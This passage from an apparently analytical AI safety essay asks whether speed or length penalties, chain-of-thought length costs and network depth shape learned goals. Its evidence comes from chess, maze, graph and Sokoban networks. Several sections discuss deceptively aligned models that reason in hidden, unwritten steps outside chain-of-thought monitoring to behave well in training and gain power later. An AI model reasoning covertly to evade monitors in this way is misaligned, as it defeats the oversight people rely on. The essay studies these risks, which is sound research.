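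The ratio affects how much compute a network spends on stored answers. Storing routes through a million mazes takes 40 million bits. If each parameter holds one bit, a dense network spends 80 million operations on these parameters for every token, even when the text has nothing to do with mazes. The same storage takes about 2.5 million operations per token at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio, and about 2.6 billion with the shared weights.

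A mixture of experts should therefore make stored heuristics more attractive relative to search, and weight sharing should do the reverse. The shadow prices depend on the task as well as the architecture. If a task has few regularities to store, extra parameters may be of little use even if they add little compute.

The number of layers affects serial depth more than whether the network has experts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixtures of experts are likely to have less serial depth than dense models. They designed one with 11.4 billion active parameters and 91.3 billion in total, and their automatic calculator gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. But their design had only 28 layers, and a mixture of experts doesn't need to have so few. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports an upper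 bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts whose name indicates about 4 billion active parameters. This is higher than the 14,856 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator gives for the dense Gemma 3 27B.

### What double descent says about speed

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argued from double descent that choosing the fastest network that fits the data would select roughly the worst size. The reply was that the double descent experiments varied width, not depth.

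Widening the example network slows it much more if "speed" means total work than if it means serial depth. Doubling its width to 8,192 gives it four times as many parameters and nearly four times as much work per token, but increases its serial depth by only 5%. Doubling the number of layers doubles the parameters, the work and the depth. If only width varies, the argument therefore counts against a penalty on total work but has very little bearing on a penalty on depth.

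The evidence is ambiguous even for total work. In a dense network, total work and the number of parameters grow together, so an experiment that varies width can't show whether a network does badly because it computes too little or because it has only just enough parameters to fit the data.

Mixtures of experts make it possible to vary the number of stored parameters while keeping compute per token about the same. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that they overfit more to repeated data than dense networks do. Its largest networks of each kind have about a billion active parameters, but the dense one has a billion in total and the mixture of experts has 8.5 billion. Networks like these do about the same amount of computation with their weights, so that amount can't explain differences in how much they overfit. This suggests that at least part of what looks like an effect of speed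 is an effect of stored parameters. But the study concerns repeated data, and a comparison at equal compute doesn't by itself explain the peak in double descent.

Hubinger notes that penalizing depth instead means giving up half of the possible speed priors, because it replaces circuit size with circuit depth and average runtime with maximum runtime. A depth penalty avoids the problem with double descent, but because it doesn't penalize average runtime, it leaves a deceptive model free to do its extra reasoning on easy tokens.

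## Written reasoning, looped models and penalties on length

A language model that writes out its reasoning can use many forward passes on one problem. Its runtime depends on how much text it writes, which developers can limit or penalize during training. Penalties on the length of visible reasoning are the closest thing to a speed prior in current practice.

### How text adds serial steps

A written token carries a result back to the network's first layer, so the computation can continue on the next pass. In the 32-layer example network, a thousand tokens of reasoning allow a computation to run through up to 32,000 layers in sequence.

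Each token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, it carries at most 17 bits, but that is enough to record one step of many algorithms. For example, ten bits can identify any of a thousand junctions in a maze, so a network could carry out breadth-first search by writing about one token per step.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a general version of this. A transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, for example by writing one gate's output per token. The theorem allows a different transformer for each input length, so the weights can hold information that is useful only at that length.

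Other theorems relate the amount of text to the length n of the input:

| Tokens of visible reasoning | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, but nothing beyond context-sensitive ones |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
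| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The logarithmic and linear rows come from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20, and a few dozen tokens of reasoning add little, since L is fairly close to TC⁰. A linear number of tokens adds much more. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. Tracking the rearranged cups in He and colleagues' experiments is a task of this kind. The upper limit in the linear row, context-sensitive languages, covers what a program can recognise with memory proportional to its input.

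*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also credits Merrill and Sabharwal with the result for polynomial amounts of text. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the proofs typically simulate a Turing machine. The written tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape, and each pass carries out one step. They add that a linear amount of text is enough for any function that can be computed in linear time, at least for an idealised transformer in which attention reads only the best-matching positions.

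These results concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the results don't show whether training can teach a network to use the extra steps well.

The number of tokens a task needs depends more on its serial depth than on its total work. One pass performs billions of operations, and any work that can run in parallel within that pass needs no extra tokens. A network might therefore do a million independent checks before writing one token. But if a task takes a thousand checks that each depend on the one before, the 32-layer network has to write at least 31 tokens before its last pass, even if it does one check in every layer.

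### Loops and padding

Looping adds serial steps without adding text or parameters. A looped transformer runs its first layers once, repeats a middle block several times, and then runs its last layers. A 2025 Google paper, described by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), found that k layers repeated L times perform nearly as well as an ordinary network of k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. Eight layers repeated four times would do about as well as 32 layers on those tasks, with a quarter of the parameters.

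Padding, which appends blank symbols to the input, adds width instead. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) use n^k blank symbols, one for every way of choosing k positions in the input. For example, to check whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero, a transformer could test one triple at each of a million blank symbols.

Padding alone leaves a transformer within TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that polynomial padding and about (log n)^d loops together give exactly the class TC^d, whose circuits are like those of TC⁰ except that their depth may grow as (log n)^d. With d = 1, such a transformer can already decide whether a path connects two points in a graph and whether a given grammar generates a sentence, which are both probably too hard for a fixed number of layers. For a million tokens, even (log n)² is only about 400,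 so the loops are far fewer than the tokens.

Together, these classes for all values of d make up NC, the problems that can be solved very fast with enough parallel hardware. With a polynomial amount of written reasoning, a model can solve every problem in P, which most complexity theorists believe is larger than NC. Svete and colleagues show that if the network's numbers keep a constant number of bits as inputs grow, the same loops and padding give AC^d, whose circuits have no majority gates.

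One pass through a loop can do more than writing one token because it updates every position at once and passes on all the internal values. With a 1,000-token context and a width of 4,096, it passes on about four million numbers, while a token carries 17 bits. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result showing that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that written reasoning can do in the same number of steps. It also cites a result showing that they can do some computations that written reasoning can't when the number of steps is logarithmic in the input length.

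OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses loops, under the name "recurrent depth" (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the example network's depth would be the same as adding another 32 layers or having it write one more token.

A loop lets a network run many serial steps with few parameters, so its runtime can grow with little increase in its length. Each repetition still uses the developer's computation, and if the network controls its number of loops, the developer can penalize it for using many.

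### Caps on text

The context window, which is the most text a model can take into account at once, now sets the maximum runtime. A window of 2^20 tokens, about a million, acts much like the cap of 2^20 steps in the maze example. If each step takes one token, breadth-first search needs about 4,096 tokens and fits easily. Blind search would need a million full windows. Even if each pass tried a thousand routes in parallel, blind search would still need about a billion tokens, so the cap rules it out.

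Developers and users often set a lower limit. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in three sizes, each with five or six settings for reasoning effort. The user then partly chooses the trade-off between speed and quality for each question, long after training has selected the model's goals.

A limit can also apply during training. ThinkPrune, a 2025 method by Hou and colleagues, gives a model no reward for an answer that exceeds a set number of tokens, and lowers that limit in stages. This halved the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and reduced performance by about 2%, which suggests that much of the original reasoning was unnecessary for getting the answers right.

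### A price per token

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers, so a developer can put a price on text by subtracting something from the reward for each token. The technical report on Kimi k1.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, gives one such formula. The model writes several answers to each question, and an answer of length ℓ receives

reward = c + w × s, where s = 1/2 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

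Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, w is a weight the developer chooses, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest answers to that question. If an answer is wrong, any positive s counts as zero, so it gets no bonus for being short.

Suppose w is 1 and the answers range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens:

| | 2,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
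| Correct | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Each additional token in a correct answer lowers the reward by 1/8,000 of the reward for being correct. In general, the reward for being correct equals the penalty on (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)/w tokens. At this weight, the longest correct answer still earns more than any wrong one, so a model that could be sure of answering correctly can't gain by giving a shorter wrong answer.

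In practice the model can't be sure, so the size of the penalty determines how much more thinking is worthwhile. Above 6,000 tokens, another 800 tokens lower the reward by 0.1 whether or not the answer is right, so they have to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. At the short end, where the penalty affects only correct answers, a smaller improvement is enough on questions the model usually gets wrong. Going from 2,000 to 2,800 tokens is worthwhile if it raises a 90% chance of success by about six and a half points, but a 10% chance needs to rise by less than one point.

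The penalty per token also changes during training. If the answers to a question come to differ in length by only 800 tokens, the penalty per token becomes ten times as large as before.

Moonshot found that the length penalty could slow down early training, so it started without the penalty and switched it on later. For a version of the model meant to answer briefly, it combined the penalty with a much lower limit on length. This version solved 60.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the version that reasoned at length solved 77.5%. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Moonshot also lowered the limit.

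This penalty grows linearly with the number of tokens, whereas Levin complexity rises by only ten bits when the count goes from 1,000 tokens to a million. It applies to the length of each answer the model actually writes, so over many questions it penalizes average runtime, the version that Colognese preferred in 2022. It does not penalize program length. Comparing tokens with parameters requires knowing how much reward an additional parameter would bring. Suppose a million additional parameters would raise the average reward by 0.001. At 1/8,000 per token, the penalty for eight more tokens per answer would cancel that gain.

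### Networks that learn when to stop

Penalising networks for computation time predates language models that reason in text. In 2016 Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time, a method for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The network may repeat its computation on an item before moving on. After each repetition it produces a number between 0 and 1, and it stops once these numbers add up to almost 1. Training minimises the task's loss plus τ × (N + R), where τ sets the strength of the penalty, N is the number of repetitions, and R is 1 minus the sum of the numbers produced before the last repetition. R is included because N changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

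The weight τ sets how large the penalty on steps is relative to the loss, and Graves found that results were sensitive to it. The method improved performance considerably on artificial tasks such as sorting. The gain was small for predicting the characters of Wikipedia articles, but the network took more steps where the next character was hard to guess, such as after the end of a word.

PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, has the network output a probability of stopping at each step. Training minimises the expected loss plus β times the distance between the network's distribution of stopping times and a geometric distribution, in which the probability of stopping is q at every step. A geometric distribution gives n steps the probability q(1 − q)^(n−1), so part of that distance is a penalty of log 1/(1 − q) bits for each additional step. After multiplying by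 β, the penalty per step is β bits when q is one half and about 0.15β bits when q is one tenth. In the terms of the maze example, this penalty is linear. The rest of the distance rewards some variety in stopping times, so a network that always stopped at once would also be penalised.

One of PonderNet's results is relevant to Hubinger's worry that speed and generalisation conflict. The task was to determine whether a list had an odd or even number of non-zero entries. After training on lists with up to 48 such entries, the network also did well on lists with 49 to 96, using more steps. Hubinger's example was a program that saves time by writing out a fixed number of repetitions. A network that can vary how long it loops can be quick on easy inputs without building in that limit.

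Several later designs combine learned stopping with transformers. The Universal Transformer (2018) repeats a single layer and uses Graves's rule to decide how many times to apply it at each position. Google's Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) sends each token through a shared block a varying number of times. In one version, the developer fixes the share of tokens that continue to each further round, which caps average runtime instead of penalising it. Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance in the same year, replaces PonderNet's geometric distribution with a uniform one, which gives every permitted number of loops the same probability. The loss term that uses this distribution therefore no longer favours stopping early.

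Early exit is also now a practical method. In 2022 Schuster and colleagues at Google published CALM, which lets a language model skip its remaining layers once an intermediate layer predicts the next token with enough confidence. It made generation up to three times as fast. But adding early exit only after training saves computation without affecting which solution training selected.

*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Colognese's 2022 essay, also considered "pondering", in which a network runs repeatedly and uses its earlier output as a scratchpad. It proposed either starting training with few runs per task and allowing more until the results are good enough, or penalizing the average number of runs. Developers now do almost exactly the latter when they penalize the length of visible reasoning, though mainly to save money. The essay had predicted that commercial pressure would help,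 since programs that cost less to run are attractive whether or not they are safe.

The essay also noted a weakness in penalizing the number of runs. A network can lower the penalty only by cutting whole runs, and each run of a large network does a lot of computation. The penalty is the same whether a run uses all of that computation for the task or a tenth of it for something else.

### How much models do without writing

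A penalty on tokens misses any computation that a model does without writing. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues measured how much 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), could work out this way. They used 43 sets of questions on mathematics, coding, knowledge and other subjects, and prevented the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

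The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the time a person needs to answer it with pen, paper and calculator. Where nobody had measured that time, they ran small trials or had another model estimate it. They then fitted a curve to each model's results to find the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days).

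A second scale measured each question by the length of the shortest successful reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote in eight attempts. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing any reasoning itself. If each token were penalized by 1/8,000 of the reward for a correct answer, o3-mini would lose almost a fifth of that reward on such a question, while GPT-5.5 would lose nothing.

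Ward and colleagues compare their trend with an earlier estimate for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning. The doubling time in that estimate was 182 days, about half as long as in their own trend. They conclude that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning, and that what a model can do in a single pass has grown more slowly. Some of their questions test recall, so their measure doesn't reflect reasoning alone. It may also be too low, because models trained to reason in text may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once.

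GPT-6 Astra has since gone well beyond this. The British government's AI Security Institute tested it for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the figures. Without written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model tested. At the rate Ward and colleagues found, an increase of that size would take about 2.8 years. The two studies used different questions and different human baselines, so the 40-minute figure can't simply be added to the earlier curve.

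Loops may have contributed, but greater depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation if Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is right. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the base model is the network before any training to follow instructions or reason. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the correlation with perplexity.

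Networks that predict text better therefore seem to do more in each pass. They could do so through better stored knowledge, shortcuts that replace several steps with one, or methods that run in parallel, none of which needs a higher cap on serial depth. A measurement in human minutes doesn't show which of these is responsible, and it can't be converted into a number of layers or steps.

### Does a price on tokens change the goal?

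No published experiment appears to have tested whether a length penalty changes which goals a model learns. Studies of these penalties report length and accuracy, which can both change while the goal stays the same.

Shorter written reasoning is weak evidence about a model's goals in particular, because more capable models often need less text anyway. In an essay published in Chinese by 机器之心 as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Raschka argues that Astra's reasoning is shorter because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, but that difference alone doesn't show that their goals differ.

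In theory, a penalty on tokens could still matter. Carlsmith estimated that a simpler goal saves a deceptively aligned model at most a million parameters, which is equivalent to eight tokens per answer at the rate given above. If the model had to write more than eight extra tokens per answer to reason about training, it would lose more reward than it gained from the simpler goal. The linear penalty is therefore strong enough to reverse the result under Levin complexity, where adding eight tokens to a 2,000-token answer adds about 0.006 bits.

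This works only if the additional reasoning has to appear in the text. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not to make complex long-term plans, such as behaving well in training to gain power later. They expected models to reach about 25 minutes by 2030, which they thought would allow much more. Astra's 40 minutes are for mathematics, and that skill may not carry over to reasoning about its own training. But models can clearly do more and more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a model that has already stored its conclusion needs even less text.

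Moonshot's length penalty compares the length of each answer only with the lengths of the same model's other answers to the same question. If every answer contains the same 50 unneeded reasoning tokens, the shortest and longest both grow by 50 and no reward changes. Training can remove those tokens only if the model sometimes leaves them out. A fixed penalty per token has the same limitation in methods that score each answer relative to the group's average, because subtracting the average cancels any penalty that all the answers share.

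The timing of the length penalty may matter more, because Moonshot introduced it after the model had already learned to solve problems. By then the model may have acquired its goals. If early goals tend to persist, a late penalty would shorten the reasoning a model uses to pursue its goals without changing those goals.

The penalty's effect on search depends on whether the mazes repeat. With the 200 fixed mazes, a model that writes out a breadth-first search uses 4,096 tokens. Each token is penalised by 1/8,000 of the value of a correct answer, so the model loses about half that value. A model that has stored the routes avoids this penalty, so training would favour storage as long as the network has room for it. If every maze is new, stored routes get no reward, while search still gets about half. The best response to the penalty is then to search with fewer wasted steps, so the model keeps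 the same goal and pursues it more efficiently.

Like other runtime penalties, a penalty on tokens could favour convenient proxy goals, because pursuing a proxy may take less written reasoning than working out what a user would want in an unusual situation.

Colognese suggested filtering out poor shortcuts by keeping only the fast programs that pass a test of generalisation. A commenter replied that most of the programs that pass would be the same shortcuts, patched just enough to pass. The same objection applies to testing for goals, because a model selected to be brief and to behave well on a known set of test situations could have just learned those situations.

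A direct experiment would train copies of one model with different penalties per token, applied from the start of reinforcement learning in some copies and only near the end in others. The training tasks would have to allow both an intended goal and a proxy that takes less computation. Researchers would then compare what the copies do in new situations where the two conflict. Every copy would need the same token budget in this comparison. Otherwise a model with the intended goal might fail only because it had learned to stop reasoning too soon.

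## Whether trained networks learn search or stored heuristics

To find out whether networks learn search or stored heuristics in practice, researchers have examined the internal computations of networks trained on chess, path-finding and box-pushing puzzles. Several of these networks look ahead or plan, but some look only a few steps ahead, and stored heuristics sometimes override the result of the search.

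### Vendrov and Wentworth on inner search

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov argues that search takes capacity away from the stored policy. Only a strong preference for short programs could make up for that loss, and Vendrov thinks gradient descent has at most a weak one. The discussion below the essay adds that gradient descent tends to find functions with a small norm, a measure of overall size, and that such functions need not have short descriptions. Musat's theorem connects small norms to short descriptions, but only for networks that can loop without a time limit.

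Vendrov makes exceptions for tasks with few regularities, such as randomised mazes, and for evolution. A genome has to fit the instructions for a whole brain into a small space, so evolution selects for short descriptions. Current networks have more parameters than they need and face no such bottleneck. That could change if, for example, developers trained one network across a great many machines with slow connections.

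John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that search can take much less computation than this argument assumes. He defines search as a procedure that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. The crudest version tries candidates one after another. Better methods reuse the answers to subproblems, or first solve a simplified problem to find out where to look. Such techniques work on many problems, so a network can store them once and reuse them. In the maze example, breadth-first search uses one such technique, marking visited junctions, which helps with every maze.

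Part of the dispute is about what counts as search. Vendrov measures search by the number of candidates evaluated, so he thinks a person who reasons by analogy and checks a few dozen possibilities is barely searching. Wentworth counts this as search because the method is general. But the discussion also produced a testable prediction. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero combine a tree search with a neural network that suggests moves. Vendrov expected that the network alone does not search, even though it is trained to imitate the results of a search. A commenter thought the network was probably the clearest example of search in any current system.

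### Look-ahead in one forward pass

The best evidence on whether trained networks learn search or stored heuristics comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that works much like AlphaZero. Most studies use a version with a 15-layer, 109-million-parameter transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The transformer assigns a probability to every legal move in one forward pass. The full program also runs a tree search, which the researchers switched off.

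If description length alone decided what training produces, a chess network should search the whole game, because a short program can try every continuation to the end. Levin complexity would hardly change this, because it adds only the logarithm of the running time. Chess has very roughly 10^45 positions, and one step for each adds about 150 bits. A limit of 15 layers rules out exhaustive search, so the network should combine stored knowledge with whatever look-ahead fits. A penalty proportional to running time could produce the same mixture if it were neither too small nor too large.

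In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook move before it plays the knight move.

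To test this, they ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position. They copied the internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original one and measured how much less likely the right move became. The square of the player's second move, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. Replacing its values after the middle layers reduced the odds of the right first move by as much as a fall from 50% to 13% would. Replacing the values for the most important of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

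They also found a part of the network that carries information from the square of the later move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single attention value there to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier could read the square of the later move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

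This counts against Vendrov's expectation, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and they followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer and alternative lines. The network represents moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though it represents the seventh only faintly. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another, so it must process more than one. The component that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most in puzzles where the opponent captures on the square of the first move, and much less in others.

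*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) replaced the components of a newer Leela network with approximations that are easier to interpret, then traced the computation behind each candidate move. These computations run largely in parallel, which suits a network with capped serial depth. Running them in parallel also adds little description length, because the network applies the same weights to every square.

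We would expect a cap on computation to produce a horizon of about seven moves, whereas a preference for short programs doesn't explain why the network would stop there. We can't tell from these results whether the limit comes from a cap or from a penalty that grows linearly with computation, since either could limit how far ahead the network looks.

### Stored preferences that overrule look-ahead

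A network can work out the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the 15-layer network's output stage to its internal values after each layer to see which move it would have played had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

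The look-ahead was still working in these cases. A classifier could predict the player's next move from the network's internal values with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solves. But the last layers shift towards safe play, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the values in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

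None of the penalties for length and runtime predicts this behaviour, because calculating an answer and then discarding it takes extra code and time. But these measures compare programs that do equally well on the training data, and Sandmann and colleagues think positions like these almost never occurred in training. A preference for safe moves probably improves play in ordinary positions, so training was unlikely to remove it. They checked that the training objective wasn't the cause by running the tree search that generates Leela's training data, which put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move.

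In the same measurements, the network's rating in a tournament between layers was 993 after six layers and 1,117 after twelve, but 2,268 after all fifteen. This fits a fixed limit on depth better than a penalty for each layer used, since a penalty would encourage the network to finish early. However, the output stage was trained to read only the last layer, so the test may underestimate how much the earlier layers have computed.

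In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tried to improve the newer Leela network by letting it play against itself without tree search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 81% of their mate-in-four puzzles, up from 77%, and played at least as well as before. Most of the gains came from puzzles where the original network had already ranked the right move near the top. In 71% of its failures, the original network had ranked the right move second.

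A version trained only on puzzles improved the most at solving them but lost about 260 rating points in ordinary play. We would expect this from Vendrov's argument if look-ahead and stored knowledge compete for the same capacity. But narrow training can also overwrite useful knowledge when a network has capacity to spare, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### More depth with the same number of parameters

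Few experiments vary runtime without also varying length. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) includes one in a larger study of chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers to predict how good each move is, using 15.3 billion estimates from Stockfish, a chess program that uses search. To choose a move, they ran the network once for each legal move and played the move with the best prediction.

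Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have done so by storing positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a position in the training data. In tests with a much smaller network, they varied the number of layers and made each layer narrower or wider so that the number of parameters stayed the same:

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Best move chosen in ordinary positions |
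|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

These networks have about the same description length and do about the same total work, so they differ mainly in serial depth. A cap on serial steps predicts that eight layers should do so much better than two or four, while description length and a penalty on total work do not. The cap also predicts that extra layers stop helping once it no longer limits the computation. None of these measures explains why four layers did worse than two.

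Ruoss and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may be able to carry out more search steps. The experiment can't confirm this because a deeper network could also use its layers to combine more complicated heuristics. Nobody examined the internals of these networks for the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela.

In the same study, Leela's policy network solved 88.6% of the puzzles in a single pass and 99.6% with a tree search of 400 simulations. The loop that runs such a search is short, and Levin complexity adds only about nine bits for 400 times the runtime. A preference for short programs would therefore favour learning the loop, but the network can't run it in its 15 layers.

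### Path-finding depends on the training data

The section on fixed compute described a parallel maze search that doubles its reach in each round. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) found that training can produce this kind of method.

Saparov and colleagues gave small transformers a list of one-way connections between points, along with a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a path. The networks had six layers and processed up to 41 points. When the training graphs were random, most goals were only one or two steps away, and the networks failed on more distant ones. They then built a training set in which short and long searches were equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't work. Networks trained on this set were almost always right.

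The researchers reconstructed the networks' method by disrupting attention values one at a time. For each point, the network keeps a set of other points reachable from it. Each layer merges sets that overlap, so a set can double in size from one layer to the next. The networks didn't always merge the largest sets available, probably because they had more layers than the task needed. One network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 14 steps but no more.

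A preference for short programs predicts that a network will learn a general method when the training data rule out simpler rules, and the cap predicts that the method will be parallel. Neither explains why networks with eight layers became less likely to learn the task at all as the graphs grew. Making the networks bigger didn't reliably help. Letting them search one step at a time, as a model does with visible reasoning, didn't reliably help either, although three layers were then enough for every graph size tested. Penalties for length and runtime rank finished programs, but they don't measure how hard it is for gradient descent to reach them.

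Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out when training favours a heuristic instead. Their networks had to decide which points in a graph are connected by a path. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this when connected points are at most 3^L steps apart (nine steps for two layers), but that it fails on some graphs with longer distances.

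They trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 points. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same type, but it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten points, even though no path in these graphs is longer than nine steps. Their analysis of the simplified transformer suggests why. Alongside the general method, the simplified transformer learns to predict that two points are connected if both have many neighbours, which is usually correct on random graphs. When a path is too long for the network to trace, this rule still gives the right answer, so training strengthens it.

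When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with longer paths from the training data, the ordinary transformer learned a method that also worked on the chains. A cap predicts this result because examples beyond it can teach a network to use heuristics even on problems it could solve by search.

The deeper networks Ye and colleagues tried also failed on the chains, even though three layers should be enough for every path in a graph with 20 points, since none can be longer than 19 steps. The simplified transformer also did poorly when its training graphs were too easy for its number of layers, so a deeper network may need harder examples before it learns to use its depth.

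On some graphs, a shortcut can always determine whether a path exists between two nodes. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers reach near-perfect accuracy on grids but struggle to generalise on disconnected chains. It proposes that a network can represent a grid with a few coordinates and use them to compute whether a path exists. Such a rule is likely to be both shorter and faster than a search, so it would have the lower total at every exchange rate between length and time.

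Arithmetic is harder to explain. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of one general method. The usual method of adding numbers is short and takes few steps. If there are enough different sums to cover, it should score better than a large collection of rules under length alone, Levin complexity or a moderate linear penalty on runtime, and for short numbers it should also stay under the runtime cap. The finding that networks can use heuristics instead suggests that ease of learning can matter more than length or runtime.

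### A recurrent network that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. Several studies examine a recurrent network called DRC. The main version has three layers and runs them three times per move, so it performs nine layers of serial computation for each move. It also keeps internal values from one move to the next, so a plan can develop over many moves.

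The network could hardly have stored a solution to every training level. It has 1.29 million parameters and trained on 900,000 levels. If a typical solution has 50 moves and each move takes two bits, storing all the solutions needs 90 million bits. At 32 bits per parameter, the whole network holds about 41 million bits. Description length, Levin complexity and any moderate linear penalty on computation time would all favour a general method.

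*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found plans in the network's internal values and showed that changing these plans changes what the network does. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time. The network's planning resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets in parallel.

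In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used the network's internal values to predict, with over 90% accuracy, where boxes would move up to 50 steps later. Giving the network six extra steps to compute before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. These steps add 54 layers of serial computation but no parameters.

The network also learned to gain extra time. It sometimes walks in circles before a push that it can't undo, and its plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times. It takes these detours even though training imposes a linear time penalty of 0.1 per step.

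A rough calculation shows why the step penalty doesn't prevent pacing. Six steps incur a penalty of 0.6. Finishing a level gives a reward of 10, plus at least 1 for the last box. If a solved level takes 40 steps and a failed one runs to a limit of 120, finishing also avoids 8 in penalties. Success is then worth about 19 more than failure, so six steps of pacing increase the expected reward if they raise the chance of success by more than about three percentage points. A penalty several times as large might have led the network to act sooner and plan less.

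DRC's design could separate length from runtime, because repeating the same layers adds steps without adding weights. Taufeeque and colleagues also studied a smaller version, but it changes both, because it has one layer and runs it once. They found similar behaviour in that version, and they also found a plan in a network without recurrence. A network therefore doesn't need recurrence to represent a plan, though recurrence gives it more time to improve one.

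### How the Sokoban network chooses a path

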